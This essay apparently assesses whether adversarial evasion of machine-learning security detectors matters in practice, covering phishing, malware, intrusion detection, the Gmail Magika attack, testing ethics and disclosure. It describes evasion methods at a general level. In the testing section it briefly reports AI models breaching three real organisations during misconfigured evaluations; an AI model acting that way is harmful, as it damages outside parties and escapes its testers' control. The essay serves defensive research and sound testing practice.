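Few researchers attack a whole product. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 88 papers on machine learning attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only 20% of the papers included experiments on real systems. About 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion, while 63% used images. If a result must show harm to count, most of this research has not demonstrated a security problem.

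Some researchers want a standard about that strict. Nasr and colleagues argue that researchers should also look for real systems and develop attacks that cause a specific harm, instead of only imagining applications for a model and attacking those. Song and colleagues use a looser standard and count a working file as a success once it evades the static layer.

The case for requiring evidence of harm rests on three claims. Products have several layers, so evading one is not enough. Attackers use the easiest method, which is rarely an algorithm that searches for adversarial samples. And defenders have limited time, which they should spend on attacks that hurt people.

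### How much one layer adds

Facebook's spam defences in 2022 show why an attack on one model may achieve little. When a spammer tried to post a pornographic image with a link, Facebook checked whether a program was doing the posting, whether the account was fake or stolen, and whether it behaved like a spammer's, for instance by acting unusually fast. The last defence was a set of models that examined the content itself, and researchers usually attack this kind of model.

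A blocked spammer doesn't learn which check blocked them. The check for automation also stops the rapid, repeated queries that many black-box attacks need. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's parent company, Meta, give no figures for how much spam gets past each check. Their account therefore explains how the system is built but doesn't measure how well the layers work.

Evading a public research model is also weak evidence that an attack would evade a commercial product. Song and colleagues found that over 80% of attacks on one machine-learning model also worked on another, but fewer than 7% carried over between these models and commercial antivirus engines.

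Even so, having other layers does not make the loss of one harmless. Suppose a layer lets through a share s of unaltered malware, and the remaining layers let through a share k of whatever reaches them. The share that gets through everything is s × k. If an alteration gets every sample past the first layer and changes nothing else, the share becomes k, so the number of successful attacks grows by a factor of

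k / (s × k) = 1/s.

Kaspersky's test network missed about 40% of unaltered malware, so evading it completely could multiply successful attacks by 2.5 at most. The researchers' alterations came close to that limit. Completely evading a layer that normally misses only 1% could multiply successful attacks by 100. If the other layers together also miss 1% of what reaches them, the success rate would rise from one attack in 10,000 to one in 100.

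The other layers reduce the number of samples that get through, but not the factor by which evasion multiplies that number. The true factor could be higher or lower if the later layers catch the newly admitted samples at a different rate. Still, by this calculation, evading a component matters most when that component had been working well.

### What phishers did in 2022

To find out whether criminals use adversarial samples, Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022. The term "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" six.

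They then examined records from a security company whose phishing detector uses several image models, for example to recognise logos and login forms. In July 2022 this detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and sent the 9,174 it could not classify confidently to human analysts. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be adversarial.

The criminals used simple methods. They blurred, cropped or stretched logos, changed how a company's name was written, or left the name out. Blurring appeared on 23 of the 100 pages and cropping on 20. None of this requires calculations from a model's internals, although the researchers acknowledge that they cannot prove how the criminals made any particular page.

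The study supports the claim that attackers prefer methods that take little effort. It also shows that real attackers try to evade AI detectors and sometimes succeed. A research paper can therefore be right that a detector is weak even if no criminal would bother with the method it describes.

However, the search may have missed the most successful attacks. An attack algorithm can optimize for a confident benign label, but the 9,174 pages would not have included any with that label, because analysts received only pages that the detector was uncertain about.

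It is also unclear how much harm the 100 pages did. In Yuan and colleagues' study, participants failed to recognise 37% of the pages that criminals had got past a commercial detector that same month, so pages of this kind can deceive people. Neither study traced a loss to these pages.

### What an attack costs

The resources an attacker needs are central to the demanding position, but researchers often measure them badly. Of the 88 papers in the review, 27% did not mention them. Those that did often counted things like queries to the detector and left out the attacker's time and expertise.

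Apruzzese and colleagues illustrate the problem using data from a contest in August and September 2021. Participants altered ten phishing pages to evade seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams evaded every detector with every page. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, so by that measure the winners' attack took the least effort. But third place went to one person who finished in 12 days, while the two winners, both scientists at Kaspersky, took all 42 days of the contest. The fourth-placed team made 9,982 queries, probably with a program that needed little human effort.

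The number of days isn't a good measure of work either, because the winners deliberately waited to see how others did. The detectors also returned an exact probability for every page, which makes an attacker's job easier than it would be against most products. The contest still shows that a criminal who pays for labour and gets queries for free would rank the attacks quite differently from a researcher who counts queries.

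Vendors make similar calculations. In July 2022, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said that the main expense in an attack was building a tool that produces many varied attacks with no obvious feature in common, rather than optimising an adversarial sample. He asked "why prioritize this one?" when plenty of more common attacks already got past detectors.

That is a good reason to repair other weaknesses first, but a weaker reason to ignore this one, because once someone has built and shared a tool, other attackers can use it with much less effort than it took to build.

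### Eight supposedly real attacks

Raff and colleagues took a different approach and examined cases that others had presented as real-world attacks on machine learning. Most came from a list kept by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. They looked for six reasons to discount a case:

- The attacker had an easier way to reach the same goal.
- The attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wants.
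- Defences outside machine learning would largely have prevented it.
- It took place only in an academic setting, with selected data and without the full system.
- Academics attacked a real or realistic system, but without malice, and it is unclear who else would want to.
- Someone reported the weakness to the company, which responded, but nobody had confirmed criminal use.

At least one reason applied to seven of the eight cases. The exception, a 2011 dispute in which Google accused Microsoft of copying its search results, did not require an attack on a model.

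Criminals stole money in only one of the cases. They used stolen photographs and faked videos to get past facial recognition at a Chinese government tax office, then used fraudulent invoices to obtain $77 million. Raff and colleagues discount this case because fingerprints or in-person registration would have made the fraud much harder. They may be right, but that is an argument about the best remedy, and the loss was real. Treating objections about remedies like objections about whether harm occurred makes the evidence of harm look weaker than it is.

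Two of the cases concern security detectors. In one, researchers built a copy of Proofpoint's spam filter, using information that the filter added to e-mails, and found messages that evaded both the copy and the original. Raff and colleagues consider the risk low because the researchers had not attacked other parts of the product. Their source for this is Proofpoint's own response, which is similar to Kaspersky's assurance that its other components would catch what one model missed. In the other case, which concerns the antivirus product Cylance, Raff and colleagues concede that a more robust model was one of the few workable remedies.

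The eight cases can't show how common such attacks are, because Raff and colleagues left out cases that lacked independent documentation and those in which people had fooled a system without using algorithms. They also expect that adversarial attacks will eventually become the easiest kind of attack if companies improve only their ordinary security and the accuracy of their models.

### The dispute over network intrusion detectors

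A network intrusion detector monitors traffic and alerts administrators to signs of an attack. The sceptics' case is strongest here, because outsiders can see little of the system. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, describe the obstacles an attacker faces. The detector sends its verdicts to administrators, so an attacker cannot learn from them. The detector also converts traffic into features before the model receives it, and the attacker doesn't know which features are used. Some features depend on the victim's replies, which the attacker does not control.

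Features also constrain one another. For example, an attacker can't make a connection last longer while shortening all the gaps between its packets, the small units in which data travels. So, as with programs, a change calculated on features may not correspond to any real traffic that still does damage.

elShehaby and Matrawy identify three attacks from 2023 to 2025 as the most practical, and find a catch in each. One adds random padding to packets without any knowledge of the detector, but this can make the traffic easier to detect. Another infers the detector's behaviour from signs such as response times, which also vary for unrelated reasons, and the attacker has to stay on the network for a long time to observe them. The third trains a substitute model, but according to elShehaby and Matrawy it assumes access to half of the target's training data. They still think such attacks could be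 "lethal", so their position is less absolute than their title.

They also tested whether regular retraining protects a detector. Using traffic recorded in 2018, they built three models and calculated adversarial changes with full knowledge of one day's version. The changes greatly reduced that version's accuracy but had much less effect on versions retrained one and two days later. Accuracy returned to above 90%, even though the new training data contained no adversarial samples.

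In the experiment, the researchers altered features directly, which they regard as unrealistic, to give the attacker every advantage except up-to-date knowledge. But the attacker in the test did not plan for retraining. In their work on Gmail's file-type model, Nasr and colleagues found that an attack prepared on one retrained copy of the model succeeded only 35% of the time with 10 changed bytes, compared with 90% when they had the target itself. An attack prepared on many copies at once was nearly as effective as a direct attack. Identifying file types is a different problem from analyzing network traffic, but the result shows that an attacker can plan for retraining.

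In a later paper, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) repeat that attacks based on a model's internals are not particularly practical against real intrusion detectors. They add that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using one. They cite Apruzzese and colleagues for this, but that evidence ends in 2022, so we can infer little from it about what attackers have done since.

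The same paper also gives a reason to test components anyway. It compares about 2,200 model configurations under white-box attacks. A small network with about 30 features resisted the attacks better than much larger networks that had been through adversarial training, in which a model learns from altered samples. Under the heaviest attack, fewer than 30% of attempts succeeded against the small network, compared with more than 50% against the large networks of the same general type. A developer could choose the better design at no extra cost, without waiting to see whether anyone would attack it.

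Choosing the small network may not help against the attacks that elShehaby and Matrawy consider most practical, such as padding packets at random. They think the network resists attacks partly because of gradient masking, meaning that the attack algorithm gets less useful information from the model. An attacker who pads packets at random doesn't use that information.

### The case for an early warning

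The opposing position is that evading the static layer matters because that layer is supposed to stop a file before it can do anything. Later layers may react only after some damage, or may fail altogether, as one product's did in Song and colleagues' offline test with ransomware.

Some deployments have few defenses after the first check. A mail gateway with its sandbox switched off judges attachments without running them, and the company that operates it may not know what protects the recipient's computer. For that company, a static test is close to a test of its whole service.

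An error in one component can also weaken the others. The calculation with s and k assumed that the remaining layers work as before, but some components control what those layers examine or whether their results count. For example, a list of trusted files can override a detector, and a model that misidentifies a file can send it to the wrong scanner. The number of layers is then misleading, because one mistake can disable several of them.

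Finally, a vendor that waits for victims starts the repair after the losses. Proving that an adversarial sample caused a loss may take a long investigation, and the vendor then has to develop and test a remedy. If Raff and colleagues are right that these attacks will become relatively cheaper, criminals will already have a reason to use them when the vendor starts work.

This position can justify work on any weakness, but every product has more flaws than its developers can repair. A high evasion rate doesn't show which flaws are urgent. To judge that, developers have to know what happens in the product after the component makes a mistake.

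### The file-type model in Gmail

The attack on Gmail tests both positions, because Nasr and colleagues measured the failure of one component, Magika, and then tried to get malware through the whole service. Magika is a model that identifies a file's type. Gmail uses it alongside older rules to decide which specialised scanner should examine an attachment. Google reported that Magika let its AI scanners for malicious documents examine 11% more files.

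Magika identifies file types and does not detect malware itself. But if it misidentifies a malicious PDF as another type of file, the PDF scanner may not examine it, and the malware could get through even if every scanner works correctly.

Google had published Magika, and Gmail used a copy with the same parameters, so attackers had white-box access to part of a production system. Raff and colleagues had rated white-box evasion "impractical" in 2023, reasoning that anyone who knew that much about a company's systems would probably have easier ways to do damage. That reasoning does not apply to a model the company has published.

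The researchers worked with 1,130 files, ten for each of the 113 types that Magika recognised. At first they ignored whether the altered files would still open, and changing five bytes was enough to make Magika misidentify 90% of them. They then changed only the parts of a file that can vary without damaging it, and tested seven formats, including PDF, ZIP and Word documents (70 files, if they used only the ten they had for each format). With this restriction it took 13 bytes to reach 90%, and the attack always succeeded when there was no limit on the number of bytes.

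The 90% is the share of files whose type Magika got wrong, not the share of malware that got through Gmail. The researchers selected the files by type, not because they were malicious, and did not use any malware scanner's verdict to calculate the figure. The files in their demonstration against Gmail were the only ones they checked to confirm that malicious functions survived.

### One PDF through the whole pipeline

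As far as the published account shows, that demonstration involved one malicious PDF. Nasr and colleagues refer to "samples" elsewhere, but they don't say how many there were or give a success rate for the pipeline.

Gmail's other checks made the attack harder. Gmail refused attachments with the extension for Windows programs, and it apparently sent any file with a PDF extension to the PDF scanner, regardless of Magika's result. The researchers therefore had to remove the extension and make both Magika and older file-type checks misidentify the file. With the Gmail team's permission, they then sent the file to a second account of their own, and it arrived.

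A recipient using Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux, could open the file normally because that system can recognise a PDF without its extension. On other systems, the attacker might have to persuade the recipient to restore the extension, and some would refuse. The gateway failed by delivering the file, but many recipients would have had to take another step before it could harm them.

One success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 2.5%, using the same 95% interval as for the ransomware tests. The researchers had also picked the file for the purpose. One delivery is enough to prove that the attack was possible, but it leaves the success rate unknown.

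A more serious gap is that the researchers do not report whether Gmail blocked the original PDF, with or without its extension. To avoid Gmail's quick scan for known malware, they chose a PDF that popular antivirus scanners missed. Gmail's own PDF scanner might have missed it too. If Gmail would have delivered the original, the attack on Magika made no difference.

A simple model shows how much depends on this. Let r be the share of malicious files that Magika sends to a wrong scanner, c the share that the right scanner would catch, and w the share that a wrong scanner would catch. If these are independent of one another, the share delivered is

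r × (1 − w) + (1 − r) × (1 − c).

Suppose the right scanner catches 95% and a wrong one 10%. Without an attack on Magika, r is close to zero and Gmail delivers 5% of the malware. If r rises to 90%, the share is

0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.815, or 81.5%.

But if the right scanner also catches only 10%, which is conceivable for malware that popular scanners miss, Gmail delivers 90% of it regardless of how Magika classifies the files. The values of c and w here are invented. Nasr and colleagues measured something close to r, for files that reach Magika without a helpful extension, but did not publish c or w.

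### The repair and its measured effect

Nasr and colleagues tried several defences before they found one that worked well enough. Adversarial training lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97% when it covered changes of 10 bytes, and to below 90% when it covered 15. Gmail handles so many files that even a small loss of accuracy affects many people.

Before Gmail's private version of Magika reads a file's bytes, the system now scrambles them with a secret key, using one round of the Advanced Encryption Standard, a widely used cipher. More rounds would hide more from attackers but make it harder for the model to recognise file types. Attackers can still study the public version of Magika, but they cannot reproduce the scrambled input that Gmail's version receives. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file.

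To test the defence, the researchers acted as an attacker with large resources, training 512 substitute models and looking for changes that fooled all of them. They had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Google has put the defence into Gmail.

The 90% figure with 13 bytes is for an attacker who has the model, while the 20% figure with 50 bytes is for one who has to work with substitutes, so the difference between them can't be read as the effect of the defence. An attacker who obtained the private model and its key could still succeed, and one who could only query the private model directly would do better than 20%.

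An attacker can also change more than 50 bytes. Most common formats have room for more than 1,000 changed bytes near the start of the file, and in Nasr and colleagues' own tests, the defended model made mistakes when enough bytes were changed at random. The defense's main benefit is probably that publishing Magika no longer gives an attacker the exact model that Gmail uses.

Both percentages describe Magika alone. In the invented example, lowering r from 90% to 20% would reduce the share of malware delivered from 81.5% to 22%, but nobody has published the corresponding figures for Gmail. The researchers say none of their attacks still works against the deployed system, but they give no results from a repeated delivery test.

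Even with these gaps, the case is a good argument for acting early. Google did not wait for a victim before repairing a weakness in a service that handles billions of attachments. The demonstration on one PDF helped show why the component mattered, but the repair relied on component-level tests, which let the researchers compare many defences quickly.

### What a component-level result can claim

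Most products have several layers, so a researcher who has evaded one cannot assume that the attack would succeed. If a vendor claims that the attack would fail because the product has other layers, it has to show that one of them would stop the same sample, and that the evaded component doesn't control whether that layer examines it. Researchers can help by describing what the product does with a file after the component has mislabelled it, and they should say so if they don't know.

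The claim that attackers choose easier routes is well supported for phishing in 2022, but much less so for anything later. Their choices also change with the relative difficulty of different attacks. A published model, a shared tool or a repaired weakness elsewhere can make an unattractive attack worthwhile, so a judgement that an attack is unlikely needs a date and occasional review.

Limited time is the premise that holds up best of the three, but it justifies ranking repairs rather than disregarding results. Apruzzese and colleagues propose estimating how likely an attack is from its cost and benefit to the attacker, then weighing the likely damage against the cost of a defence. An unlikely attack can still deserve attention if the repair is cheap. For example, if a weakness has a 1% chance of causing a $5 million loss, a complete repair is worth up to $50,000.

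A researcher who has tested only one component can properly claim that a particular version of it mislabels a stated share of functional samples, at a stated threshold and level of attacker access. This is a vulnerability that a vendor may have good reason to fix. If the researcher knows how the component fits into the product, they can also predict what could go wrong next, as long as they label it as a prediction.

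To claim that users are in danger, the researcher would also need evidence about the rest of the product and some reason to think that criminals would choose this attack over simpler methods that already work, such as blurred logos.

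## Harm that the test itself can do

Only more realistic tests can provide the evidence that a component-level result lacks, and these tests can hurt people. Using a private copy of a model to label a file carries almost no risk. Running the file on a connected machine may spread it to other computers, and sending it through a working mail service may affect the company's staff and customers. The most realistic test would be an actual attack, with real malware used on people who know nothing about it.

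### Who can get hurt

*A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) focuses on the first step in assessing a study's ethics, identifying everyone it could affect. For tests with adversarial samples, the list starts with bystanders on the network. *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012) adapts the ethics of medical research to computing and gives the example of a researcher who runs live malware to observe its contact with the criminals controlling it. Even behind several layers of protection, the malware could accidentally infect other people's computers.

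The risk that malware escapes from the laboratory grows with the size of the test. Suppose, for illustration, that it escapes in one run out of 1,000, independently each time. A test of 30 samples on four products takes 120 runs and has an 11% chance of at least one escape. Using 300 samples would measure the success rate much more precisely, but it would take 1,200 runs and raise the chance of an escape to 70%. A tester who wants ten times as many samples therefore needs better containment.

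Testing a production service can affect its other users and the people who run it. USENIX, an association that runs a leading security conference, lists possible harms in the conference's 2026 ethics guidelines. They include the use of computing time and human effort, damage to the state of the system, and effects on ordinary users.

Tests can create extra work for people, which is easy to overlook. The phishing detector that Apruzzese and colleagues studied sent analysts 9,174 pages in July 2022 because their classification was uncertain. If a researcher had submitted 1,000 altered pages that month and all had reached the analysts, their workload would have grown by about 11%, and real phishing pages might have waited longer. Staff can also become subjects of an experiment without agreeing to it. Researchers at the University of Minnesota submitted deliberately vulnerable changes to Linux,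 the open-source operating system, without the consent of its developers, who objected.

The test can also contaminate the vendor's training data. An altered program may contain pieces of harmless software that the researcher added to fool the detector. If the vendor trains a model on many such files, the model could learn to treat those pieces as signs of malware and block the harmless software they came from, causing false alarms for customers who knew nothing about the test.

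Safety and realism also conflict in studies with human participants. Yuan and colleagues told their participants that the study was about phishing and showed them only screenshots, so nobody could lose a password. Sending imitation phishing messages to people who don't expect them would be more realistic, but it would deceive them. *The Menlo Report* describes how a researcher might even ask an ethics board for permission not to tell them afterwards, on the grounds that learning of the deception would hurt them more than malicious actions would. USENIX generally expects researchers to explain even a mild deception afterwards. An imitation page can at least record that a visitor typed something without storing the text.

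Criminals can reuse altered samples or attack code that a researcher releases, so people may lose files or money long after the test ends.

### Filtering the connection

Testers used to protect bystanders by disconnecting the laboratory from the internet, but that no longer works for products with a cloud layer. In its 2009 guidance on these products, AMTSO calls "first do no harm" one of the main principles of testing and proposes a filter at the gateway, the point where the test network meets the internet. The filter gives each product full access to the addresses and services it needs, and the tester can block, redirect or slow everything else, including the malware's traffic. At a minimum, the malware must not be able to send spam, take part in attacks that overload a website, or spread to other networks.

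The filter can change the result, because a product may judge a program by the addresses it contacts and the format of the data it exchanges. Suppose a product recognises a particular worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, only after the worm has reached a second machine. If the filter stops the worm from reaching any other machine, the product won't recognise it. The tester can avoid this by adding a second machine to the test network for the worm to attack.

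A baseline run behind the same filter would show whether the filter had disabled the attack, but not whether it had removed a clue the product normally uses. To determine that, the tester needs to know what the product examines. AMTSO encourages vendors to explain which behaviour their products analyse and which online services they contact.

The product being tested may also send samples or confidential data from the test machine to its vendor, and AMTSO says testers may have to decrypt this traffic to check. AMTSO also tells testers to warn their internet provider about unusual traffic and, if they rent machines, to follow the hosting company's malware rules.

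All of this depends on the filter working as intended. On 30 July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Testers therefore have to verify isolation before they rely on it. One simple check is to run a harmless program that tries to reach the tester's own outside server by every route the malware might use. The tester should repeat the check after any change to the network, and watch the gateway during the test for connections the plan did not allow.

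### Imitation servers, false data and resets

Tests of products that protect AI agents need similar precautions, because an agent can send messages, buy things and change account settings. The seventh principle in AMTSO's 2026 draft guidelines is that tests should be safe, controlled and reproducible, with no unnecessary risk to public systems, real users, production data or other people's infrastructure. Under the same principle, if the results could reveal a new attack or a way around a product, testers should follow responsible practice for disclosure and repair before publishing, or remove the dangerous details.

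This can conflict with the draft's next principle, which asks testers to disclose enough for readers to understand what they tested and how. AMTSO partly addresses the conflict by asking testers to keep the prompts, logs and other raw records long enough for the vendor, and where appropriate an independent checker, to examine them. Readers of the public report still have to trust the people who saw the unpublished material.

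To protect outsiders during the test, the draft calls for malicious servers, poisoned documents and similar material to be kept on local machines, put behind access controls, or "sinkholed", meaning that the network redirects traffic meant for them to a harmless destination. An imitation server is safer than a criminal's, but the product may have recognised the criminal's server by its address. If the tester gives the malware a new address, the product can't use that clue and looks worse than it is. A real server may also send further instructions or programs. If the imitation doesn't, the malware does less damage, but the product also has less suspicious behaviour to detect, so the test could make the product look either better or worse than it is.

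The draft allows only synthetic or approved data, which rules out real customer records, passwords, payment cards and live user accounts. Some synthetic data is too obviously fake to test a product properly. A product that scans for card numbers may ignore digits that don't form a valid number, and an AI model may release a password labelled as a test even though it would withhold a realistic one. Testers can make the data look genuine, for example by using correctly formed card numbers that belong to no account, but they then need a reliable way to tell it from real data if there is a leak.

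Resets mainly protect the next run from the effects of the previous one. AMTSO says testers should normally reset the agent's conversation and short-term memory, the files, the test database and the state of any outside servers between independent scenarios. But a reset can't recall an e-mail the agent has sent or remove a sample from the vendor's servers. Frequent resets also erase what a product has learned about normal activity, which may make detection harder.

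AMTSO does not expect a test to be perfectly realistic. It asks testers to report any compromise that could affect the interpretation of the results, including which behaviour was real, which was simulated, and which outside services the tester controlled.

### When to stop

*The Menlo Report* advises researchers to plan for accidents, with a procedure for limiting the damage and a list of people to notify. For a malware test, the plan should include stopping rules. A tester might stop the whole test after one unexpected outside connection, or as soon as a sample reaches someone else's account.

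A stopping rule can also limit damage inside the test, but it affects what the test measures. If the tester switches off a machine when ransomware encrypts the first decoy file, the test shows that the attack does damage but not how many files the product would have saved.

Stopping at the first success creates a statistical problem. Suppose a tester sends altered files through a mail service one at a time, stops when one arrives, and reports one success divided by the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the average reported rate is

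−p × ln(p) / (1 − p).

If a tester stops at the first successful attack and divides one by the number of attempts, the estimated success rate averages about 26% when the true rate is 10%. The estimate is too high on average because the test always ends on a success, sometimes on the first attempt. Stopping at the first success is the right choice if the tester only wants to show that an attack is possible, since further attempts add risk without adding much evidence. To estimate a rate, the tester should fix the number of attempts beforehand and stop early only for safety.

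### How the Gmail team limited the risk

Nasr and colleagues did most of their work on copies of Magika, the file-type model, so that part of the work did not affect Gmail users. They used the live Gmail service to check that it behaved like the public version of Magika and to demonstrate the attack with a malicious PDF.

The researchers got permission from Google's Gmail team before trying the attack on the production system. They sent malware only to themselves, and the altered PDF went to a second account they controlled. They checked separately, in isolated environments, that the demonstration files' malicious functions still worked. After studying possible defences, they worked with the product team on a fix, and the team approved publication of the results.

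A good way to test a mail gateway is to send the sample through it but run the sample only in isolation. The researchers did not have to infect an ordinary computer to show that the gateway had failed. Testers can compare the fingerprint of the delivered file with that of the file that worked in isolation. If they match, the gateway let a working sample through, and only the protection on the recipient's computer remains untested.

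Using their own accounts made the researchers' test less realistic. A criminal would probably send the file to many strangers, which might alert Gmail, and some recipients might report it. A single message between two of the researchers' own accounts gives Gmail far less to detect, so a large campaign might have failed after the first few deliveries.

### Testing a live service without permission

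Most of the Gmail researchers worked for Google or Google DeepMind, so they could ask colleagues for permission. An outsider may get a refusal or no answer. Even an ordinary test of an antivirus program with an internet connection uses a live service, because the program sends queries and files to the vendor. Kaspersky detected 500,000 malicious files a day in 2025, so thirty new samples would add very little, and the vendor built the service to receive malware from customers. Using an algorithm to send thousands of nearly identical files to find one that passes is much harder to describe as ordinary use.

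*The Menlo Report* does not treat consent as an absolute requirement. It argues that ethical review should depend on whether research could harm people, not on whether they are formally its subjects. Under the US rules it describes, an ethics board can waive or alter informed consent if four conditions hold:

- The research involves no more than minimal risk to the subjects.
- The waiver does not harm their rights or welfare.
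- The researcher could not practicably do the research without it.
- Where appropriate, the subjects receive further information afterwards.

These conditions concern people, not companies, but they are a useful check for a live test. Suppose a researcher wants to send five altered PDFs through a mail service to their own account. The risk to other users is probably minimal, and the researcher can tell the company afterwards. The third condition is harder to meet. The live test may be unnecessary if the company publishes the model or would let the researcher test a separate copy of the service. The case for it is stronger if the company ignores every request and no copy exists.

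USENIX's 2026 guidelines also allow tests of live services without informed consent, but only after a careful analysis of the possible harm. Researchers have to look for ways to reduce even small risks, including smaller experiments and methods that take more work. They also have to say which risks remained and why. They can't justify a test just by citing similar earlier research or the approval of an ethics board, which may know little about computer security.

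USENIX no longer requires an ethics appendix for its 2027 conference, but it strongly encourages one and can still reject papers on ethical grounds. It expects established research methods to need only limited ethical analysis, so authors and reviewers can focus on new or substantial risks. This will save effort on studies done entirely in a laboratory. But sending altered malware to detectors is also an established method, and its risk depends on where the samples go. A researcher who moves from a private model to a live service should do the full analysis, even if the attack is familiar.

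### What the law and contracts allow

A test approved by an ethics board can still be illegal. *The Menlo Report* notes that privacy and trespass laws may still require consent from a system's owner or from the people communicating through it. The report says researchers should identify the applicable laws and contracts and design the study to respect them. If laws conflict with each other or with the public interest, researchers need an ethically defensible reason for what they do and must accept responsibility for the consequences.

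In May 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that federal prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research under the country's main computer-crime law. The policy covers people who test in a way designed to avoid harm and use what they learn mainly to improve security. A tester who sends malware only to their own account has a much stronger claim to this protection than one who sends it to strangers. But the policy does not stop a company from suing, and it does not bind prosecutors elsewhere. In 2024 a German court fined a security researcher in a case about an exposed password, even though he had reported the problem.

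A service's terms of use may also forbid the test. For its 2025 conference, USENIX said that researchers who broke such terms should justify this in the paper. The 2026 guidelines say that researchers should at least have weighed the risks and concluded that the breach was appropriate, but may leave some or all of the details out of the paper. Researchers therefore don't have to publish details that a company's lawyers could use against them, but readers can't judge the justification for themselves if those details are missing.

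The legal risk may fall on people with little say in the decision, such as a student who runs the experiment under a professor's direction. USENIX expects teams to consider this when they make decisions, so that their most junior members are free to make the choice that is right for them.

### Who controls the findings

Opponents of testing without permission can object to its risks as well as to the violation of property rights. An outside researcher can't see what a service does with a sample. The service might pass it to other products, train a model on it or hand it to an analyst, so the researcher is guessing when they call the risk minimal. Many individually harmless tests can also add up to a real burden, and no single researcher sees the total.

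Researchers are also poor judges of their own projects. In *Applying Ethical Principles to Information and Communication Technology Research*, Dittrich, Kenneally and Bailey (2013) note that researchers compete to publish, win permanent posts and deliver on grants, and that these incentives can conflict with ethical considerations. Seeking permission involves someone who knows the system and would bear some of any harm. It can also improve the evidence, because the vendor may be able to tell from its logs which layer failed.

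The case for testing without permission starts with the public's interest in knowing whether a service protects them. Criminals test it without asking, and a vendor that knows about a test can prepare for it. A vendor that can refuse permission can also decide which weaknesses outsiders get to measure. Suppose four vendors with robust products allow testing and their evasion rates average 10%, while six with weaker products refuse and theirs would have averaged 50%. Even if every published result were accurate, the published average would be 10%, while the average for all ten vendors would be 34%.

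Vendors have tried to control the publication of findings by contract. Network Associates, which then owned the McAfee antivirus brand, forbade customers to publish reviews of its software without its consent, until a New York court ruled against the clause in 2003. An informal understanding can have a similar effect if researchers depend on a vendor for future access. AMTSO accepts that testers and vendors may need non-disclosure agreements to share sensitive information. Such agreements can improve a test, but they can also prevent the tester from explaining the result.

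The Gmail study shows that a company's permission is useful but also creates a difficulty. With Google's cooperation, Nasr and colleagues could help put a defence into a very large service. But the affected team had to approve publication. The researchers report no delivery rate, and they state that Gmail would detect such a file without the alterations but report no test of this with the original PDF. Nothing suggests that Google removed such results, and the researchers may never have measured them, but an outsider cannot check.

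On balance, researchers should ask permission before sending adversarial samples to a shared service, and they should have to justify any exception. An exception is most defensible when the vendor has refused or not answered, no copy of the system is available, a handful of samples would settle the question, and those samples can reach only the researcher's own accounts. The case for an exception is much weaker for automated searches with thousands of queries, and there is no good case for sending functional malware to strangers.

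A vendor that permits testing should not be able to veto the results. Before testing begins, the researcher and vendor can agree in writing that the vendor may correct factual errors and ask for time to make repairs, but may not suppress the findings. If the vendor refuses these terms, the researcher can publish the component-level result and report the refusal, so that readers know why the rest of the system has not been tested.

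## Reporting an evasion to the vendor

Researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software usually follow coordinated disclosure: they tell the vendor first and publish after the vendor has had time to fix it. This works well when both sides agree that the flaw exists, the vendor can remove it, and the researcher can check that it is gone. Any of these conditions can be in doubt for a detector that has learned from examples.

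### When an evasion counts as a vulnerability

Every detector misses some malware, so a single missed file is not much of a finding. The researcher can send it to the vendor as an ordinary missed sample, and the vendor can block it by its fingerprint. So much new malware appears every day that vendors couldn't feasibly treat every miss as a vulnerability.

A method that gets many files past the same product is more serious than a single file that gets past it, because attackers can use the method on malware the vendor has never seen. Software flaws are usually recorded publicly under a number on the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, so that everyone can refer to them by the same name, and some evasion methods have one. *Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit* (Jana and Shmatikov, 2012) describes 45 ways to hide malware by exploiting mistakes in how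 scanners read files. Each of the 36 scanners tested was vulnerable to some of them. The CVE list has entries for these mistakes, and many of the entries name several vendors. The mistakes were in ordinary code. For example, a scanner might read a malformed archive differently from the program that later opens it, and a programmer can correct that.

CVE-2019-20634 records that Proofpoint's machine-learning spam filter could be copied, a flaw that Raff and colleagues considered a low risk. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, also lists the severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. But part of the flaw is an information leak, because the filter put its scores in e-mail headers, according to *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* in the US National Vulnerability Database. A vendor can stop showing its scores to outsiders without making the model harder to fool for someone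 who already has a copy.

Some weaknesses belong to a whole class of models. In March 2020 the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps researchers and vendors handle reports of flaws, published a note numbered VU#425163 about neural networks trained by gradient descent, the standard method. CERT/CC called it a vulnerability in the algorithm. In simplified form, if f is the trained network and x an input, an attacker can find an altered input x′ such that

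|x′ − x| < ε, but f(x′) ≠ f(x),

where ε is a small number. The definition suits images better than malware, where the size of the change matters little. CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution and notified no vendors, because the note did not concern any particular product. Such a note can warn developers, but there is nobody to whom a researcher could give a deadline.

Vendors also set their own thresholds. Elastic, which sells security software, publishes an advisory and assigns a CVE number when an issue has a "significant security impact" on its products. Elastic is authorised to assign these numbers, so it decides first whether an evasion of its own detector deserves one. MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, the original record of the Proofpoint flaw, lists MITRE as the assigner of the number and links to Proofpoint's own advisories.

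It would be better to classify an evasion by whether it works on new malware than by whether the fault lies in the code or the training. Before developing an evasion method, a researcher can set aside 100 malicious files that the product detects. If the finished method gets 80 of them past the product, the product has a vulnerability, even if nobody can point to a faulty line of code, whereas if it gets only two past, the researcher has just found two missed samples.

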